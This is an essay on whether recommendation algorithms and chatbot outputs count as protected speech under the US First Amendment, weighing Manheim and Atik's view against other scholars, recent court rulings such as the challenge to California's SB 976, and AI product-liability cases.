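Manheim and Atik first made this argument in opinion articles. They wrote *Social media algorithms are not protected speech* for The Hill after the US surgeon general warned in May 2023 that social media could seriously harm young people, and followed it with their CalMatters commentary. Their law review article, "AI Outputs and the Limited Reach of the First Amendment", appeared in a symposium on AI and the Constitution, according to the Washburn Law Journal's *Volume 63, No. 2 (Winter 2024) Table of Contents* (2024). They apply their conclusion to chatbots as well as social media, writing in The Hill that "your prompts to ChatGPT are protected speech; the AI's output is not".

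When a law restricts protected speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show a compelling reason for the law and restrict no more speech than necessary. A law that doesn't restrict speech usually needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, so a state that persuades the judge that AI output isn't speech is very likely to win.

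### One teenager's video feed

Suppose Maya, who is 15, opens a video app. A stranger has posted a clip of himself holding his breath until he faints. The company's software has deleted another clip because it showed self-harm, which the company's rules forbid. Maya watches the fainting clip to the end, and the recommendation algorithm queues six more like it. She comments on one, then asks the app's chatbot whether the stunt is dangerous.

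Manheim and Atik would protect the stranger's clip, Maya's comment and her question to the chatbot, since all of these come from people. They would also protect the deletion, because in their view a platform that filters posts is editing, whether it uses people or software. They would not protect the chatbot's answer or the decision to show Maya those six clips. Each clip would keep its own protection, but a state could regulate how the app chose and delivered the clips.

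They gave two main reasons. First, a recommendation algorithm's function is to keep Maya watching so that the company can sell more advertising, and it expresses nothing in doing so. Second, no person chooses what she sees. The company sets a goal, typically time spent on the platform, and the software learns how to reach it. Nobody at the company has decided that Maya should see fainting stunts, so there is no human speaker and no intent to communicate.

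They added that the algorithm works best when it leads users to think they have made their own reasoned decision, which is the same worry about decisional privacy that appears in Manheim's 2019 article. They compared its effect to that of threats and incitement, which the First Amendment doesn't protect and which they said provoke a reaction before the listener can think. The comparison is weak because a queue of videos is not a threat. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to add exceptions to First Amendment protection, and in 2011 it refused to create one for violent video games sold to children.

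In CalMatters, Manheim and Atik also relied on *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Hansen had tricked migrants into believing he could get them legal residency. He argued that the law against encouraging people to enter or stay in the country illegally covered too much ordinary speech, and the Supreme Court disagreed. Manheim and Atik took the case to confirm that human language is not always protected, and that a state may control words that induce illegal acts. They thought a state could, by analogy, control recommendations that induce addiction.

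Manheim and Atik conceded that *Hansen* arose in a different context, but the difference is bigger than they allowed. The Court upheld the law by reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or assist specific illegal acts. Watching too many videos is legal, and they themselves say that AI has no intent. *Hansen* supports the uncontroversial point that free speech has limits, but it does little to show that recommendations are unprotected.

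### Can moderation be separated from recommendation?

A moderation system can learn from data much as a recommendation algorithm does. Engineers might train it on thousands of posts that people have labeled hateful, and it would then identify new ones by a method nobody can fully describe. If learning from data means that no human chose Maya's six clips, it seems that no human chose the deletion either.

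Austin and Levy (2025) take this reasoning further. They argue that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it, a condition they call "speech certainty". Programmers can't be certain what a machine learning system will produce, so its output is not their speech. That rule would remove protection from much automated moderation, which Manheim and Atik want to keep.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar problem in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how platforms could remove or arrange users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, treated Facebook's and YouTube's use of content rules in their main feeds as protected editorial judgment. In a footnote, Kagan left open whether algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" are also protected.

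Barrett wrote a separate concurrence, which Newman (2025) quotes at length in *The AI Attenuation Problem*. She thought the analysis might be different for an algorithm that simply shows users what it predicts they will like, which is close to Manheim and Atik's position. But she also asked what happens if a platform's owners use an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave the tool to determine which posts are hateful. She doubted that a human had necessarily made an expressive choice in that case. Manheim and Atik would still protect the tool's decisions.

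This weakens their argument from autonomy more than their argument from function. When software deletes the self-harm clip, it applies a rule that people wrote because they thought such clips should not be on the app, whereas the queue of fainting clips doesn't reflect anyone's opinion about fainting. In *TikTok After Moody*, Zhao turns this distinction into a two-part test based on the data that engineers feed the algorithm and the goal they give it. If the algorithm uses only data on how users behave (what they watch, like and share) and its only goal is engagement, Zhao argues, it can't transmit anyone's view of the videos.

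Real feeds may be more complicated, because a company can instruct its algorithm to rank conspiracy videos lower, so that a single score combines a prediction about the user with a judgment about the content. Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, two law professors whom Zhao cites, think the number of algorithms with no content standards is "probably close to nil". Their article is called *Lochner.com?*, after the 1905 case that Manheim had invoked against judges who struck down rent control. Zhao answers that platforms nearly always use such standards to moderate content but needn't use them to recommend it. That answer rests on Illinois's allegations about TikTok's algorithm, which the state still has to prove.

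Jack Balkin, another law professor, objects that people chose engagement as a goal, so a feed designed to increase it carries out human purposes. Zhao replies that this would protect even a list of posts in date order, since somebody chose that order too. But a bookseller who hands you a novel because you liked the last one is surely speaking. Zhao's best response is that people who choose for an audience can't help judging the content as well, and the bookseller has probably read the novel.

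### California's limits on feeds

A federal judge in California has accepted much of this distinction. The state's SB 976, passed in 2024, stops platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behavior unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A trade association challenged the law first, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of it take effect, according to the California Attorney General (2025, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children*). Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own cases.

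On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules on feeds while those cases continue. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), he found that the companies would probably lose their First Amendment claim. They had argued that a personalized feed tells users "We think you will be interested in this content". Davila called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that a ban on self-harm content is a moral judgment, but that recommending cat videos doesn't mean a platform's directors approve of cats.

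Manheim and Atik had written in CalMatters that a recommendation algorithm "mostly reflects back personal data". The ruling is similar, but that doesn't show that they influenced it. Davila had already written in 2024 that feeds based only on a user's past activity convey no apparent message. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting California, says that Davila cited it several times (EPIC (2026)).

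Under the law, Maya's app would need a parent's permission before it queued clips based on what she had watched. She could still search for clips or follow the people who post them. Mackey (2026) objects in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that the permission requirement interferes with teenagers' own right to receive speech. Mackey wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that made the same argument to the Ninth Circuit with two other organizations. A critique published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) also makes this point and adds that Davila read *Moody* too narrowly.

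This objection is harder for Manheim and Atik to answer than any claim about what algorithms express, because they agree that the videos are speech. The law might still survive. California restricts one method of delivery regardless of what the videos contain, and courts often judge such rules by intermediate scrutiny. That test requires an important public interest and a close enough fit between the law and that interest. Protecting children from compulsive use might qualify as such an interest.

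The Ninth Circuit has not yet decided the companies' appeal. In August, Davila refused to suspend the rules during the appeal (MLex, 2026), and California filed its brief in October (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). In November, the three companies also sued over AB 1709, a state ban on addictive social media features for children that takes effect in January (Lecher, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, 2026).

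### Who speaks when a chatbot answers?

The chatbot's answer to Maya is a harder case because it is made of words and she asked for it. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment probably covers such answers. They agreed that a program has no rights of its own, and based their argument on the rights of the developers who shape its output and the users who read that output or use it to write. Volokh also discussed the question on the Hoover Institution podcast *AI And Free Speech*.

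American law does protect listeners even when the speaker has no rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The justices relied on the rights of the Americans who might want to read it and didn't need to decide whether foreign governments had any. Lyons (2026) argues similarly in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs are protected and that courts have never required a human author. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) expects most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors, to fail strict scrutiny.

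The argument from developers' rights is that they make expressive choices when they code, train and adjust a chatbot, as the free speech group FIRE describes in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). A commentary in Lawfare compares developers to publishers who set a newspaper's editorial direction. Manheim and Atik's own view of moderation supports this argument. If a company trains its chatbot not to teach fainting stunts, it is enforcing the same kind of rule as when it deletes a self-harm clip. It isn't obvious why that policy should lose its protection when software writes text instead of filtering it.

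Salib (2024) argues that a company that builds a chatbot isn't trying to communicate what the chatbot later produces. Chatbots can generate nearly any opinion, including many that nobody at the company holds or has considered. Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives AI output some lesser protection, as it does for other things that help people speak.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, build partly on Manheim and Atik. They quote the Washburn article on the word "freedom" in the First Amendment: "Freedom is a quality that only humans enjoy." They also observe that AI companies disown their products' output. Google, for example, tells users that suggestions from its Gemini AI don't represent the company's views. Some of the paper's claims about what AI can't do, such as produce significant innovation, are already out of date, but the legal argument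 depends instead on whether a human intended the message.

Atkinson and colleagues reply that listeners have no right to receive AI output as speech, because it isn't speech. You might find a profound message in the shape of a rock, but the city can still remove the rock. If Maya quoted the chatbot in a school essay, however, the essay would be her speech. Because limits on AI output can affect what people go on to say, Atkinson and colleagues would have courts apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny to those limits.

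The rock is a poor comparison because people ask chatbots about things like the president's record. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that government couldn't even require a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, to answer "Yes" when asked whether a particular viewpoint is correct. Atkinson and colleagues dismiss the example because they can't see how anyone would enforce such a rule, but enforcing one against a chatbot would be easy. A law forbidding chatbots to criticize the governor would keep information from voters no matter who counts as the speaker. Courts would have at least some way to strike down that law under the weaker protection that Salib and Atkinson and colleagues would keep, but no good way if AI output were never protected.

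The first American court to face the question of whether AI output is speech left it open. A mother sued the company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let product liability claims go ahead. But she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that the company could therefore defend a right to receive something the court would not yet call speech. The parties settled in January 2026, according to an analysis in Lawfare, so the court never decided the question.

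### What happens if AI output is speech?

Manheim and Atik worried in particular about liability and privacy law. In a passage from the Washburn article that Atkinson and colleagues quote, they wrote that protecting AI output would probably stop courts from treating AI as a product or holding anyone liable for its harms. They also thought companies might undercut informational privacy by claiming "free rein" over personal information, on the theory that it is an input to protected speech. That theory had already had some success in 2023, when a federal judge blocked a California law on children's data because its limits on collecting and using the data restricted companies' speech.

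In The Hill they went further and predicted that AI would be "immune to regulation", including when it helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence. That is an exaggeration. A bank that refuses loans because of race breaks the law even if the refusal comes in a letter, and the same would be true if software wrote it. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, notes, for example, that the First Amendment does not bar a defamation suit if a chatbot produces damaging falsehoods about a real person.

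Their fear about product liability is better founded. *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI*, from the Free Speech Center at MTSU, argues that product liability law was not meant to cover a chatbot's output. It relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law did not extend to the ideas in the book. If courts treated chatbots like the encyclopedia, they would close off one of the main ways to sue over bad advice.

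Calling recommendations speech has sometimes hurt the companies, though. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her 10-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. Platforms usually defeat such suits with Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what other people post. But the Third Circuit read *Moody* to mean that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them, as the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* explains.

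Other plaintiffs have won cases that did not settle whether recommendations are speech. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for defective design in a suit by a woman who said the platforms had damaged her mental health in childhood. Zhao reports that the judge denied a new trial in June because the verdict concerned the products' design, not what users had posted.
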